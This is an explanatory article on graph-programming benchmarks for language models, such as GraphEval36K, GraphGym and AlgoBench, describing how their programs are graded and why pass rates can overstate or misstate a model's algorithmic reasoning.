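# Measuring algorithmic reasoning in language models with automatically graded graph programs, and how pass rates mislead

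## What a graph-coding test is and how it is run

A graph-coding test measures how well a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write programs that solve problems about networks. A tester gives the model a written problem, the model replies with a program, and a computer runs the program on many networks for which the tester already has the answers. The result is a percentage, usually called the "pass rate". Since 2024, several research groups have published such tests and used the percentages as evidence about how well models reason, which kinds of network cause errors, and whether commercial models are ahead of models that anyone can download.

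### Graphs

Mathematicians call a network a graph. It consists of nodes, which might stand for cities, people or university courses, and of edges, each of which joins two nodes. Take five nodes, numbered 0 to 4, and these five edges:

0–1, 1–2, 2–0, 2–3, 3–4

Drawn out, this graph is a triangle with a tail. A computer usually stores it as a list of pairs, [[0,1], [1,2], [2,0], [2,3], [3,4]], and most programs in these tests receive their graphs in that form. The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet there, so node 2 has degree 3 and node 4 has degree 1.

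A graph is connected if every node can be reached from every other node along its edges. The example is connected, but removing the edge 2–3 would split it into two pieces, {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4}. A cycle is a path that returns to its starting node and uses no edge twice. The only cycle in the example is the triangle 0–1–2–0, so the shortest cycle has length 3. A graph with no cycles is acyclic.

Edges can also have a direction, like one-way streets. If the arrows run 0→1, 1→2, 2→0, 2→3 and 3→4, a traveller can get from node 0 to node 4 but can never leave node 4. Reversing the arrow 2→0 removes the cycle 0→1→2→0 and leaves a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, which is a natural way to represent a degree course in which some modules are prerequisites for others. Finally, edges can carry weights, such as distances. If the road 0–1 is 4 km long, 1–2 is 1 km and 2–0 is 7 km, the direct road from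 0 to 2 uses the fewest edges, but the detour through node 1 is shorter, at 5 km, so a program that only counts edges will pick the wrong route.

### Why testers use graphs

A few lines of code can generate random graphs for a thousand new questions, and for most standard questions a well-known algorithm computes the answer. The tester also sets each graph's size, its number of edges and whether it contains a cycle, and so can change one property while holding the others fixed. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026), a benchmark of nine graph tasks, uses graphs for the same reasons, since their difficulty can be finely controlled and a program can check the answers.

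Most reasoning tests are short, but a tester can lengthen a graph question almost without limit by adding nodes, without changing the task. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures length in tokens, the word fragments a model reads. The average problem in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions, is 60 tokens long. A prompt that spells out a sparse graph of 10 nodes takes roughly 200 tokens, one of 1,000 nodes about 9,000, and one of 10,000 nodes about 117,000.

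Generating graphs at random also helps protect against contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their solutions in a model's training data. A model can't have memorised the answer for a graph generated after it was trained. But the protection depends on what the model is shown. If the model has to write a program from a written problem, only the program receives the new graphs. The written problem may be years old and have hundreds of solutions on the public web, which the model may have been trained on.

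### Stating an answer and writing a program

Two different tests share the name "graph reasoning". In a text test, the prompt contains one particular graph and the model states the answer for it. For the five edges above, the correct answer to "How long is the shortest cycle?" is 3. In a coding test, the model writes a program that must give the right answer for every graph the tester might supply.

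Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, put the difference in symbols. Write $M$ for the model, $G$ for a graph, $Q$ for the question and $A$ for the answer. A text test is then

$$M(G, Q) \to A,$$

whereas in a coding test the model first produces a program $C$, and the answer comes from executing it:

$$M(G, Q) \to C, \qquad exec(C) \to A.$$

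In this version the model still has the graph in front of it while it writes. GraphEval36K, a benchmark of 40 programming problems, takes the test graphs out of the first step. The model sees the problem and a few small examples, writes one program, and the tester then runs that program on $m$ graphs that the model has never seen:

$$M(Q) \to C, \qquad exec(C, G_i) \to A_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

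Each output $A_i$ either agrees with the expected answer for $G_i$ or does not.

Text tests limit the size of the graph, a problem that coding tests mostly avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Analyze Graphs like Professionals?*, pointed out that text benchmarks up to then used graphs of a few dozen nodes, because the whole graph had to fit in the prompt and the model had to work through it step by step. A human analyst with a network of a million nodes would write a few lines of Python. The size limit is tightest for graphs with many edges. Wang and colleagues estimate that a graph of 100 nodes in which every pair shares an edge takes about 30,000 tokens to write out, and one of 1,000 nodes takes about 3 million. Researchers still build text tests. *GraphOmni* (2026), for instance, varies the type of graph, the format in which the prompt lists it and the prompt's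 wording to see how each affects the answers.

A coding test is easier for the model in one respect, since the computer does the laborious part. It is also stricter, because a method that works on one graph may fail on another. *GraphEval2000* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example, in which the problem was to return the length of the shortest cycle in an undirected graph, or −1 if there is none. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a program that runs a breadth-first search from each node in turn, visiting the nearest nodes first. Each search stops at the first cycle it finds, and the program returns the length of the shortest one.

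This program correctly gives 3 on the triangle with a tail. Wu and colleagues also ran it on a six-node graph with the edges 4–2, 5–1, 5–0, 0–3, 5–2, 1–4, 1–3 and 3–4. The right answer is again 3, because the graph contains the triangle 1–3–4, but the program returned 4. Starting from node 1, the search visits nodes 5, 4 and 3, and then, from node 5, nodes 0 and 2. From node 4, it reaches node 2, which it has already visited, so it reports the loop 1–5–2–4, of length 4. It then stops before checking the edge 4–3, which would have closed the triangle. The searches from the other five nodes end the same way. A small change fixes the error: the program should record the loop, continue searching and keep the shortest one. Testing only on the five-node graph would not have revealed the problem.

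### GraphEval36K, step by step

Wu and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built their benchmark in two stages. The 2024 version had 40 problems, four families of graph and, according to its title, 2,000 test cases, though its data sheet lists 2,850. *GraphEval36K* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also has 40 problems, but with eight families of graph and 36,900 test cases.

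A problem here is one programming task with a written statement, for which a model writes one program. A test case is one input graph and its expected result. There are 13,400 test cases for directed graphs and 23,500 for undirected ones, an average of about 920 per problem.

#### The problems

All 40 problems come from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews and have their solutions marked automatically. Wu and colleagues used keywords in the problem statements to sort them into twenty on directed graphs and twenty on undirected graphs. They chose mostly problems that LeetCode rates medium or hard, because the models already solved nearly all the easy ones. They wrote in 2024 that most of the problems were recent, which made them less likely to be in the models' training data.

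The set covers nine concepts, including cycle detection, path finding and topological sorting, which means ordering the nodes of a DAG so that every arrow points from an earlier node to a later one. Some tasks use the language of graph theory, such as deciding whether adding at most two edges can make every degree even. Others are framed as stories. In one, a student must finish a set of courses, each with a duration in months and some with prerequisites, and the program has to return the minimum number of months needed. The solver has to recognize that this means finding the longest chain in a DAG.

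#### The graphs

Wu and colleagues generated the input graphs with NetworkX, a standard Python library for building and analysing networks. Each graph has a randomly chosen number of nodes between 20 and 200. The table defines the eight families and gives the average sizes that Wu and colleagues report. The averages for the first five families are for undirected graphs.

| Family | What defines it | Average nodes | Average edges |
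|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Far fewer edges than the n(n−1)/2 that n nodes allow | 89 | 89 |
| Planar | Some drawing on flat paper has no crossing edges | 71 | 72 |
| Regular | Every node has the same degree | 83 | 201 |
| Dense | The number of edges is close to the maximum | no figure | no figure |
| Complete | An edge joins every pair of nodes | 73 | 4,020 |
| Small-world | Most edges join near neighbours, and a few shortcuts keep all distances short | 101 | 1,661 |
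| Erdős–Rényi | Each possible edge is present with the same probability, independently of the others | 103 | 825 |
| Power-law | A few hubs have very many edges and most nodes have few | 103 | 544 |

The four sub-categories within the families are connected, disconnected, cyclic and acyclic. Not every family has all four, since a complete graph cannot be disconnected, and one with three or more nodes cannot be acyclic. The sub-categories also overlap, as with the triangle with a tail, which is both connected and cyclic.

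Some graph families have very similar averages. The undirected sparse graphs have an average degree of 1.95 and the undirected planar graphs 1.98, and both have about as many edges as nodes, so it is hard to tell the two apart from these figures alone. For the regular graphs, Wu and colleagues report an average degree variance of 0.64. All degrees in a regular graph are equal, which makes the variance zero, so at least some of the graphs in this family cannot be regular.

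Some problems work only on certain kinds of graph. The course problem requires a DAG, because a cycle of prerequisites would leave the student unable to start. Another problem allows each node at most one outgoing edge. For reasons like these, Wu and colleagues used only the sparse and planar graphs from the first five families when they tested directed problems. One of their sample problems takes three whole numbers as input instead of a list of edges. The numbers describe a row of houses along a line of streets, with one extra street between two of the houses.

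Wu and colleagues give the number of graphs per sub-category as 100 in the main text of the expanded paper and as ten in the appendix. Only 100 fits the totals, since 13,400 directed cases over 20 problems come to 670 per problem.

#### The expected answers

A randomly generated graph doesn't come with an answer, so the tester needs a reference solution, a program trustworthy enough to define the correct one. LeetCode had published no official solution for most of the newer problems, so in 2024 Wu and colleagues ran the solution with the most votes from the site's users on every generated graph and stored the outputs. They note that these solutions had passed LeetCode's own contest tests.

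#### The prompt

The model receives the problem statement, a few example inputs with their outputs, the constraints (for instance, that no edge joins a node to itself) and a code skeleton. For the shortest-cycle problem, the skeleton contains a function named findShortestCycle, which takes the number of nodes and the list of edges and returns an integer. The model fills in the body of the function and adds an explanation in words, which doesn't count towards the score.

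#### The run and the score

The grader turns the model's reply into a score. It extracts the code, runs it on each test graph and compares the output with the stored answer. The checker is the part of the grader that decides whether an output is acceptable. LeetCode keeps most test cases secret, whereas Wu and colleagues designed their framework to return the failed cases with the results, so that users can see which graphs the program failed on. They also recorded how much time and memory each program used. The diagram on the *GraphEval36K* project page shows the same sequence, starting with the statement, examples and skeleton, followed by the model's code and the result details.

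Wu and colleagues publish a passing rate for each model in each category of graph, with separate figures for directed and undirected problems. A rate over test cases can give a faulty program partial credit. GPT-4o's shortest-cycle program is wrong, but it would pass on every graph where stopping early doesn't change the answer. Wu and colleagues also submitted programs for 17 problems to LeetCode, where a solution counts only if it passes all of the site's tests.

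#### The models

The expanded benchmark covers ten models, although the abstract in the conference proceedings still mentions eight. Five are closed, meaning people can use them only through their maker's service: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini Pro from Google. The other five are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them: Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters) from Meta, Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from Alibaba and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The versions tested date from 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2026 all ten were several generations old, and their scores are very weak evidence of what current models can do. The design of the test is much less outdated, and later benchmarks have kept much of it.

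### Other benchmarks of the same kind

For ProGraph, the benchmark of Li and colleagues, human annotators read the documentation of six Python packages for graph analysis and wrote 512 problems that a programmer could solve with them. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the problems as requests from people in various jobs, and the annotators checked the result. For example, a question about connectivity became one about species in a food web. Some graphs are included in the prompt and others are stored in files, which allows graphs of up to a million nodes.

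In ProGraph, Li and colleagues use "pass rate" for the share of programs that run without crashing, and they report the share of correct answers separately, as accuracy. GPT-3.5 had a pass rate of 47.9% and an accuracy of 24.0%. ProGraph's pass rate therefore can't be compared with the passing rate in GraphEval36K, which measures correct answers. ProGraph is also unusual in using GPT-4o to check whether a program's output matches the expected answer.

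Hu and colleagues built their benchmark, GraphAlgorithm, from 239 problems on Codeforces, AtCoder, CodeChef and Kattis, four websites that host programming contests or archive their problems. They wanted problems that require adapting a known algorithm or devising a new one, since a program can solve many textbook tasks with a single call to the NetworkX library. GraphAlgorithm has 3,041 test instances, or about 13 per problem. GraphEval36K has a sixth as many problems but roughly 70 times as many test cases for each.

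GraphGym, by Wang and colleagues, uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to build most of its test from 100 seed tasks, 40 of them classical and 60 from LeetCode. The model combines up to four seeds into a new task, writes the code that generates the graphs, and drafts the reference solution and the grading script. People check the solutions. A combined task might be to delete certain edges and then count the separate pieces that remain. The 202 finished tasks come in text and coding versions, at four sizes from 10 to 10,000 nodes. In the coding version, the edges are either in the prompt (inline loading) or in a file that the program reads (file loading). Wang and colleagues use these variants to separate the difficulty of reading a graph from the difficulty of solving the problem.

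*GABench* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moved further from the original design. Its 10,400 tasks use 13 real datasets, such as social and citation networks, the largest of which has more than 3.7 million nodes. The model works as an agent, acting in several steps and looking at the result of each before choosing the next. It calls ready-made tools from a set of 84, so its success depends more on choosing and combining operations than on inventing an algorithm. A second language model judges the final reply.

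| Benchmark | Described by | Source of the problems | Number of problems | Nodes per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphEval36K | Wu and colleagues | LeetCode | 40 | 20 to 200 |
| ProGraph | Li and colleagues | Annotators, working from six Python libraries | 512 | up to 1,000,000 |
| GraphAlgorithm | Hu and colleagues | Four programming-contest sites | 239 | about 10 |
| GraphGym | Wang and colleagues | Classical and LeetCode tasks, combined by a language model | 202 | 10 to 10,000 |
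| GABench | Tan and colleagues | Templates and a language model, on real datasets | 10,400 | 26 to over 3,700,000 |

The size given for GraphAlgorithm is an estimate by Wang and colleagues. The problem counts aren't directly comparable because the unit changes from row to row. A GraphEval36K problem requires one program that works on hundreds of graphs, while a GABench task is one request about one dataset.

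### From a passed test to a claim about reasoning

Wu and colleagues describe the correctness of a program as "a direct indicator of the LLMs' understanding and reasoning abilities". The grader records only that a program's output matched a stored value on a particular graph. To draw a conclusion about reasoning from that match, a reader has to accept several further claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

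1. The grader gave the model's program a fair run. If it cuts the code out of the reply badly, lacks a library that the program needs or stops it too early, a sound algorithm gets the same mark as a bad one.

2. The stored answer is right, and the checker accepts every other right answer. A mistake in the reference solution turns correct programs into failures. So does a strict comparison when a task has several valid answers, as happens when the courses in a degree can follow one another in more than one permissible order.

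3. A program that passes these graphs would also pass others. In a complete graph with three or more nodes the shortest cycle always has length 3, so a program that prints 3 and does nothing else would pass the shortest-cycle problem on every such graph in the benchmark.

4. The percentage describes the model's skill and owes little to luck or to the method of averaging. Each model's 36,900 results in GraphEval36K come from programs for only 40 problems, and a single slip in one program can change hundreds of results together.

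5. The model arrived at the program by reasoning about the problem. It might instead have reproduced a LeetCode solution from its training data, or recognised a textbook task and called the library function for it.

6. Where the claim is a comparison, the two scores differ because of the thing under comparison. Wu and colleagues raise this difficulty about one of their own results. Most of their models did better on directed graphs than on undirected ones, but the directed problems and the undirected problems are different problems, and they found no matching pairs on LeetCode that would show whether the two sets are equally hard.

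## What writing a program shows about reasoning

A model can arrive at a correct program in several ways, and its pass rate is the same whichever way it took. Take the LeetCode problem about the shortest time in which a student can finish a set of courses. A programmer who has never met it must first see that only the longest chain of prerequisites matters. She then needs an algorithm. One that works is to go through the courses in topological order and compute, for each course $v$ lasting $d(v)$ months, the earliest month in which the student can finish it:

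$$f(v) = d(v) + \max_{u \to v} f(u)$$

The maximum runs over the prerequisites $u$ of $v$, and is zero if there are none. For example, a five-month course that requires a three-month course and a two-month course ends in month 8. The answer to the whole problem is the largest $f(v)$. Finally, she has to implement the algorithm, including routine details such as matching courses numbered from 1 to Python lists indexed from 0.

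A model can avoid most of this work by recalling a solution or calling a library function. For example, the `girth` function in NetworkX returns the length of a graph's shortest cycle. If the grader allows the library, a program for the shortest-cycle problem needs only one call to `girth` and a line that converts infinity, its result for an acyclic graph, to −1.

Even a genuine solution does not show how the model chose its algorithm. *The Invisible Lottery* (2026), a paper on how models pick algorithms, lists common tasks that have several correct methods. A program can sort a DAG topologically by depth-first search or by Kahn's algorithm, which repeatedly removes a node with no incoming edges. It can find shortest paths in an unweighted graph by breadth-first search or by Dijkstra's algorithm, which also handles weights. Either method gives a correct output, so a passing grade does not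 show whether the model chose deliberately or out of habit.

### Working by hand and writing code

When a model answers a question in text, a single answer may be right by luck. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the largest group of researchers in a small network who had all worked with one another. Llama 3 8B named four people, two of whom had never collaborated. The largest group does have four members, so a grader that compared only the number would have marked the answer correct. *GraphArena* therefore required models to name the group, but a tester who runs a model's program on hundreds of graphs gets much of the same protection against lucky answers without asking for more output.

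A coding test also doesn't measure slips in hand calculation, which are a large part of what text tests measure. The evidence comes from GrAlgoBench, the nine-task benchmark in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems*. Its 2,700 graphs have 8 to 160 nodes and are taken from real networks, such as the streets of London and the links between Wikipedia articles. The models had to work out each answer in text, with several attempts per question. On graphs of 121 to 160 nodes, none of the 17 models tested at that size reached 50% when graded on the most common answer among its attempts, and the best two scored 45%. A few reached 50% or slightly more when one correct attempt was enough.

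The researchers then gave three of the models a tool for running code and repeated three of the tasks. The table shows the percentage of questions on graphs of 121 to 160 nodes that each model solved in at least one attempt, first in text and then with code.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the triangle with the largest total weight | 60.0 → 92.0 | 86.7 → 90.0 | 86.7 → 99.0 |
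| Count the nodes within k steps of a given node | 36.0 → 96.7 | 43.3 → 100 | 26.7 → 100 |
| Find the cheapest set of edges that connects all nodes | 0 → 88.0 | 0 → 92.0 | 0 → 100 |

The last task is the minimum spanning tree problem, a standard textbook problem. GPT-5 mini solved it on every graph when it wrote code but on none when it answered in text. It clearly knew a method, and its score of zero in text reflects trouble carrying out that method over some 400 edges.

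In Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, errors in executing an algorithm were also more common than errors in selecting one. A language model labelled the errors in each response, and three postgraduates with experience of programming contests checked a sample of the labels. On tasks that require searching the graph, the rate was 35.3% for execution errors and 5.5% for selection errors. On tasks suited to greedy algorithms, which take the best-looking step each time, the rates were 48.6% and 5.7%.

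Some of the difficulty comes from the length of the prompt rather than the algorithm. In another experiment, the researchers kept the graphs at 80 nodes and 200 edges and lengthened only the node names. DeepSeek-R1's score on the triangle task fell from 100% with 4,000-token prompts to 22% with 64,000-token prompts, although both required the same algorithm.

These are good reasons to score programs, but the same researchers decided against it for their main results. They argued that once the computer stores the graph and executes the steps, the test "no longer directly evaluates the model's intrinsic reasoning ability". This objection is reasonable, particularly for the tasks in the table. For example, NetworkX has a function for the minimum spanning tree, so a perfect score in code may show only that a model recognised the task and recalled the function's name.

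The disagreement is about which part of the work counts as reasoning. Testing whether a model can follow a long procedure without losing its place requires a text test, because in a coding test the Python interpreter executes the procedure. A coding test is better for measuring whether a model can find a procedure, but only if the problem doesn't have a famous solution, so on textbook problems it measures neither ability very well.

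Tang and colleagues found that writing code helped models from 2024 on large graphs but somewhat reduced their accuracy on small ones. That is plausible, since a graph of six nodes is easy to inspect directly and a program can introduce bugs.

### The same tasks in text and in code

Wang and colleagues' GraphGym allows a more systematic comparison because it poses the same tasks in both modes. Each task has two descriptions. The explicit one uses the terms of graph theory, while the implicit one is a story about something like a transit system or a social network, in which the model has to find the graph problem. Combining these descriptions with different graph sizes and ways of supplying the graph gives up to 24 variants of a task. A response counts as correct only if it matches the expected answer exactly.

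On graphs of 10 nodes, the average score over six families of models was 66.7% in text and about 78% in code. The difference depends heavily on the model. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 84.8% in text, 83.5% in code with the graph in the prompt, and 85.6% in code with the graph in a file. It can work through graphs of this size without code, and code gave it almost no advantage. Meta's Llama models scored 35.7% in text, and 63.6% and 58.2% in the two code settings. At 100 nodes, the text average fell to 38.8%, while programs that read the graph from a file scored 74.3%.

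#### Stories and definitions

Models scored only slightly lower when a story described the problem implicitly than when the problem was defined explicitly. The average score fell from 52.5% to 49.6% in code and from 29.7% to 28.1% in text, so understanding the statement was probably not a serious obstacle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the drop is larger in code because a misreading makes the whole program wrong. For example, a model might treat a story about delivery routes as a shortest-path problem when the story describes a minimum spanning tree.

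The small gap is good evidence that these models can identify the underlying problem in a clear story. It is weaker evidence that they can do so in problem statements written by people, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the stories and an automatic filter removed tasks that a language model rated low for clarity.

#### Combined tasks

About 27% of the GraphGym tasks have a single part, and the others combine two, three or four. Wang and colleagues defined seven patterns for combining them. In the most common pattern, one part restricts the graph and the next operates within that restriction, as in finding the shortest path that uses only nodes above a certain degree. Another pattern repeats an operation on every separate piece of the graph and then combines the results.

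Scores fell steadily as the number of parts rose:

| Mode | One part | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 58.2% | 53.6% | 48.2% | 38.2% |
| Text | 33.5% | 31.2% | 26.8% | 21.0% |

These figures cover all four graph sizes. The decline is milder than it would be if success on each part were independent of the others. A model with a 58.2% chance of getting each part right would then solve only $0.582^4 \approx 11\%$ of the four-part tasks in code. The difference must be partly because many failures have nothing to do with the parts. For example, a program that runs out of time on a huge graph fails once, however many parts the task has.

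A combined task also needn't call for a new algorithm. Suppose the task is to find the diameter of each connected piece of a graph, meaning the greatest distance between two of its nodes, and to return the largest. With NetworkX this takes one line:

`max(nx.diameter(G.subgraph(c)) for c in nx.connected_components(G))`

The model has to read the task carefully and put two functions together in the right order. This skill is useful, and ordinary programming requires it much more often than inventing algorithms, but a high score on such tasks is little evidence that a model can invent algorithms.

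#### Textbook tasks and LeetCode tasks

Wang and colleagues also compared classical tasks, such as finding a shortest path, with tasks from LeetCode, which they call online-assessment tasks. They used only single-part tasks, since a combined task may draw on both sources. Every model did worse on the LeetCode tasks. The table gives the scores on 10-node graphs for the two models in each mode that scored highest on classical tasks.

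| Mode | Model | Classical tasks | LeetCode tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Code | o4-mini | 97.8% | 80.0% |
| Text | DeepSeek-R1 | 98.6% | 72.5% |
| Text | Gemma 4 31B | 98.6% | 82.5% |

In their main text, Wang and colleagues compare a range of 72.5 to 85.0% for LeetCode tasks with 97.8% for classical ones. But the 72.5% comes from a text run, and the range for code alone is 80.0 to 85.0%.

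Averaged over all models and sizes, scores on classical tasks were higher than on LeetCode tasks by 16.0 points in code and 17.2 points in text. Wang and colleagues explain this gap by saying that models can solve classical tasks by calling library functions and so "bypass substantial reasoning". This is probably true of many programs, but a model working in text has no library to call, so something common to both modes must account for most of the gap. The LeetCode tasks may be harder, although Wang and colleagues tried to balance the two groups by computational complexity. Or the models may do better on classical algorithms because these appear so often in their training data.

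Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of library knowledge more directly, by giving three models extracts from the NetworkX documentation along with each task. On classical tasks with explicit descriptions, all three models improved, with DeepSeek-V3.2 rising from 75.3% to 79.5%. On LeetCode tasks told as stories, all three got worse, with Qwen2.5-72B falling from 47.6% to 41.4%. The researchers think the models copied the standard algorithm from the documentation without adapting it to the task's unusual conditions.

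### Designing the algorithm first

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have underestimated ordinary models by making them carry out algorithms when they should be designing them. Their method, Simple-RTC (Simple-Reasoning-Then-Coding), has four steps. First, a model rewrites the question as a general problem, without the particular graph, and fixes a format for the input and output. It then writes a short program to extract the graph from the original question. Third, a model designs an algorithm and writes it as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Finally, a model turns the pseudocode into Python, which the computer runs on the extracted graph.

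On NLGraph, a set of 1,000 questions about eight standard graph tasks, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini scored 41.4% on its own and 99.3% with Simple-RTC. On another benchmark, the model on its own solved none of the larger travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With Simple-RTC, it solved 95.2% of them.

The travelling-salesman result is a good illustration of what changed. The algorithm in Hu and colleagues' example computes $D(S, v)$, the length of the shortest route that starts at a fixed city, visits every city in the set $S$ and ends at $v$:

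$$D(S, v) = \min_{u \in S \setminus \{v\}} \big[ D(S \setminus \{v\}, u) + d(u, v) \big]$$

Here $d(u, v)$ is the distance between cities $u$ and $v$. For 20 cities, the most in any of these problems, the table for $D$ has about 20 million entries. A computer can fill it in, but no model could write it out in text. The formula dates from the 1960s and appears in textbooks, so the model may only have needed to remember it.

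GPT-4o-mini scored 41.4% when it worked through the graphs in text. Simple-RTC, which scored 99.3%, adds both a step for designing the algorithm and a computer that runs the program. Hu and colleagues do not report how GPT-4o-mini does when it writes code without designing the algorithm first, so their results don't show how much each addition contributed. The closest comparison they report is GraphTeam, which also used GPT-4o-mini but looked up NetworkX documentation before writing code. It scored 97.8% on NLGraph, so most of the improvement seems to be available to any system that runs code on these tasks.

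GraphAlgorithm, their own set of contest problems, is a better test of design. GraphTeam scored 8.7% on it, and GCoder, a model trained to call graph functions, scored 3.0%. GPT-4o-mini scored 14.3% in text and 33.7% with Simple-RTC. GraphTeam's drop from 97.8% on classical tasks to 8.7% here is the clearest sign in this literature that library functions can help a system greatly on those tasks but help little elsewhere.

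#### Which model designed the algorithms?

Hu and colleagues are inconsistent about which model wrote the pseudocode. If it was a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, the improvement would be little evidence of what GPT-4o-mini can do. Their account of the experiments and a figure caption both name GPT-4o-mini as the base model for Simple-RTC, but their description of the method says they use "powerful reasoning models" for the design step and mentions GPT-4o-mini only for the coding. Their cost figures add to the doubt. Simple-RTC cost $0.0257 per problem on NLGraph, more than twice the $0.0107 for the full-size GPT-4o. That is surprisingly expensive if the method used only the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

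GPT-4o-mini still seems most likely to have done every step in the headline results, since Hu and colleagues compare it with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as the designer in a separate experiment. In that experiment, the stronger designers raised the score on GraphAlgorithm considerably while the other steps stayed the same, so it matters which model was the designer in the main one. Until someone repeats the main experiment and states which model did each step, the 33.7% is uncertain evidence about what GPT-4o-mini can design.

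### Scoring the plan and the program separately

*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the missing comparison, although it uses contest problems of all kinds. It tested 19 models on 83 problems from university programming contests and examinations, under three conditions. The model either wrote a program directly, wrote a plan and then a program that followed it, or was given a plan written by one of the people who had set or tested the problem. A program had to pass all of the contest's official tests.

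| Model | No plan | Its own plan | An expert's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

On average, models gained nothing from writing their own plans first. DeepSeek-R1 improved greatly, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, got worse, probably because a flawed plan commits the model to a flawed program. The design step alone is therefore less likely to explain Simple-RTC's success. Hadhoud and colleagues also found that a strong model's plan can improve a different model's program, so a stronger designer would have distorted Hu and colleagues' results.

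In the third condition, the models were given a correct algorithm and still failed on 62% of the problems, so a low pass rate may not indicate a lack of algorithmic ability. Hadhoud and colleagues attribute these failures to implementation. That may not explain all of them, because an expert writing for other programmers leaves out steps that the reader can supply, and supplying them takes some problem solving. Still, many models could not turn a correct plan into a program that was both correct and fast enough.

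The models rarely misunderstood a problem outright. An expert with a medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics read 22 plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for a single examination and found a serious misreading of the problem in only one. In that plan, for a problem about chains of slides that must end where they began, DeepSeek-R1 added a condition not in the statement, that every node must have as many arrows in as out, and so excluded valid solutions. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with GraphGym's finding that stories lowered the models' scores by only a few points.

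Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Code LLMs Still Fall Short of Top Programmers*, divide the work more finely. Their benchmark, MUPA, has 197 problems from Codeforces and scores a model in four phases:

1. understanding the examples in the problem statement
2. selecting an algorithm
3. describing the solution in words
4. writing the code

Grading a model's description of its algorithm gives it credit for choosing the right one even if it then makes a programming error, which a pass rate does not do. This grading is less reliable than running the program because it requires judging whether the description is sound. Chen and colleagues use a language model as the judge.

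They report that models which do well in an earlier phase tend to do well in later ones, and conclude that the earlier skill directly affects the later one. It probably does to some extent, but the correlation alone can't establish this, because a generally stronger model would do better in all four phases anyway. An experiment like Hadhoud and colleagues', which changed the plan and kept the model the same, is better evidence of causation.

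### Problems the model has seen before

None of these comparisons rules out recall. Most of the problems in GraphEval36K were new in 2024, but a model trained in 2026 may have read years of discussion about them. New test graphs don't rule it out either, because a memorised correct program works on them too.

One remedy is to keep replacing the problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* continually adds new ones from Codeforces and international contests, and medallists from such contests review the models' failed programs line by line. Hadhoud and colleagues instead chose contests that the major public sites do not host. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, since some of the problem statements may be online elsewhere.

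Another remedy is to rewrite a known problem so that the known solution fails. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) applies ten rules for doing this to 300 problems from Codeforces, AtCoder, Kattis and LeetCode. One rule increases the size of the input until the old program is too slow. Another turns a fixed situation into a changing one. For example, a program that checks whether two nodes of a fixed graph are connected can merge connected nodes into groups once and then look up each answer. This method no longer works if edges can disappear between questions, because the groups may have to split.

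Song and colleagues kept a rewritten problem only if the original solution failed on it and a new solution agreed with a slow but reliable program on small inputs. They also rejected problems whose wording was too close to the original. This left 598 of the 1,212 candidates.

Five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, solved 85.1% of the original problems on average but only 53.6% of the rewritten ones. Two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, had a similar drop of 33.3 percentage points on a smaller set of 52 problems.

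The drop does not measure memorisation alone, because the rewritten problems often require a more advanced algorithm and many would be harder even for a programmer who had memorised nothing. Song and colleagues have no control set of unfamiliar problems as difficult as the originals. Their stronger evidence comes from the wrong programs, many of which reused the algorithm from the original problem. Reused and slow algorithms were much more common than ordinary programming mistakes. When Song and colleagues showed GPT-4o the most similar original problem as an aid, it reused the old algorithm more often.

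GPT-4o-mini solved 44.3% of the rewritten problems when it wrote the code straight away and 81.8% when Song and colleagues asked it to reason first. Many of its failures can't have been due to a lack of ability, because it could find an algorithm that fitted the new conditions but often didn't unless the prompt asked it to reason.

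## Extracting and running the submitted program

To test a model's program, the grader has to find it in the reply, run it and read the result. A correct program can fail at any of these steps.

### Finding the program in the reply

Language models usually surround their code with an explanation of the method and perhaps an example of its use, so the grader uses a fixed rule to extract the program. If the rule takes the first code block, a model that prints a draft and then a corrected version is graded on the draft. If the rule takes only the required function, any helper function defined separately is left out, and the program crashes when it calls the helper.

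The function's name has to match too. GraphGym's grader looks for a function called `solve`, places it in a prepared program that loads the graph, and runs the result, so a correct function called `shortest_cycle` would fail. GraphEval36K's skeleton already contains the right name, which makes this mistake less likely. But its functions follow LeetCode's format and belong to a class, so a grader that calls them as ordinary functions will get an error.

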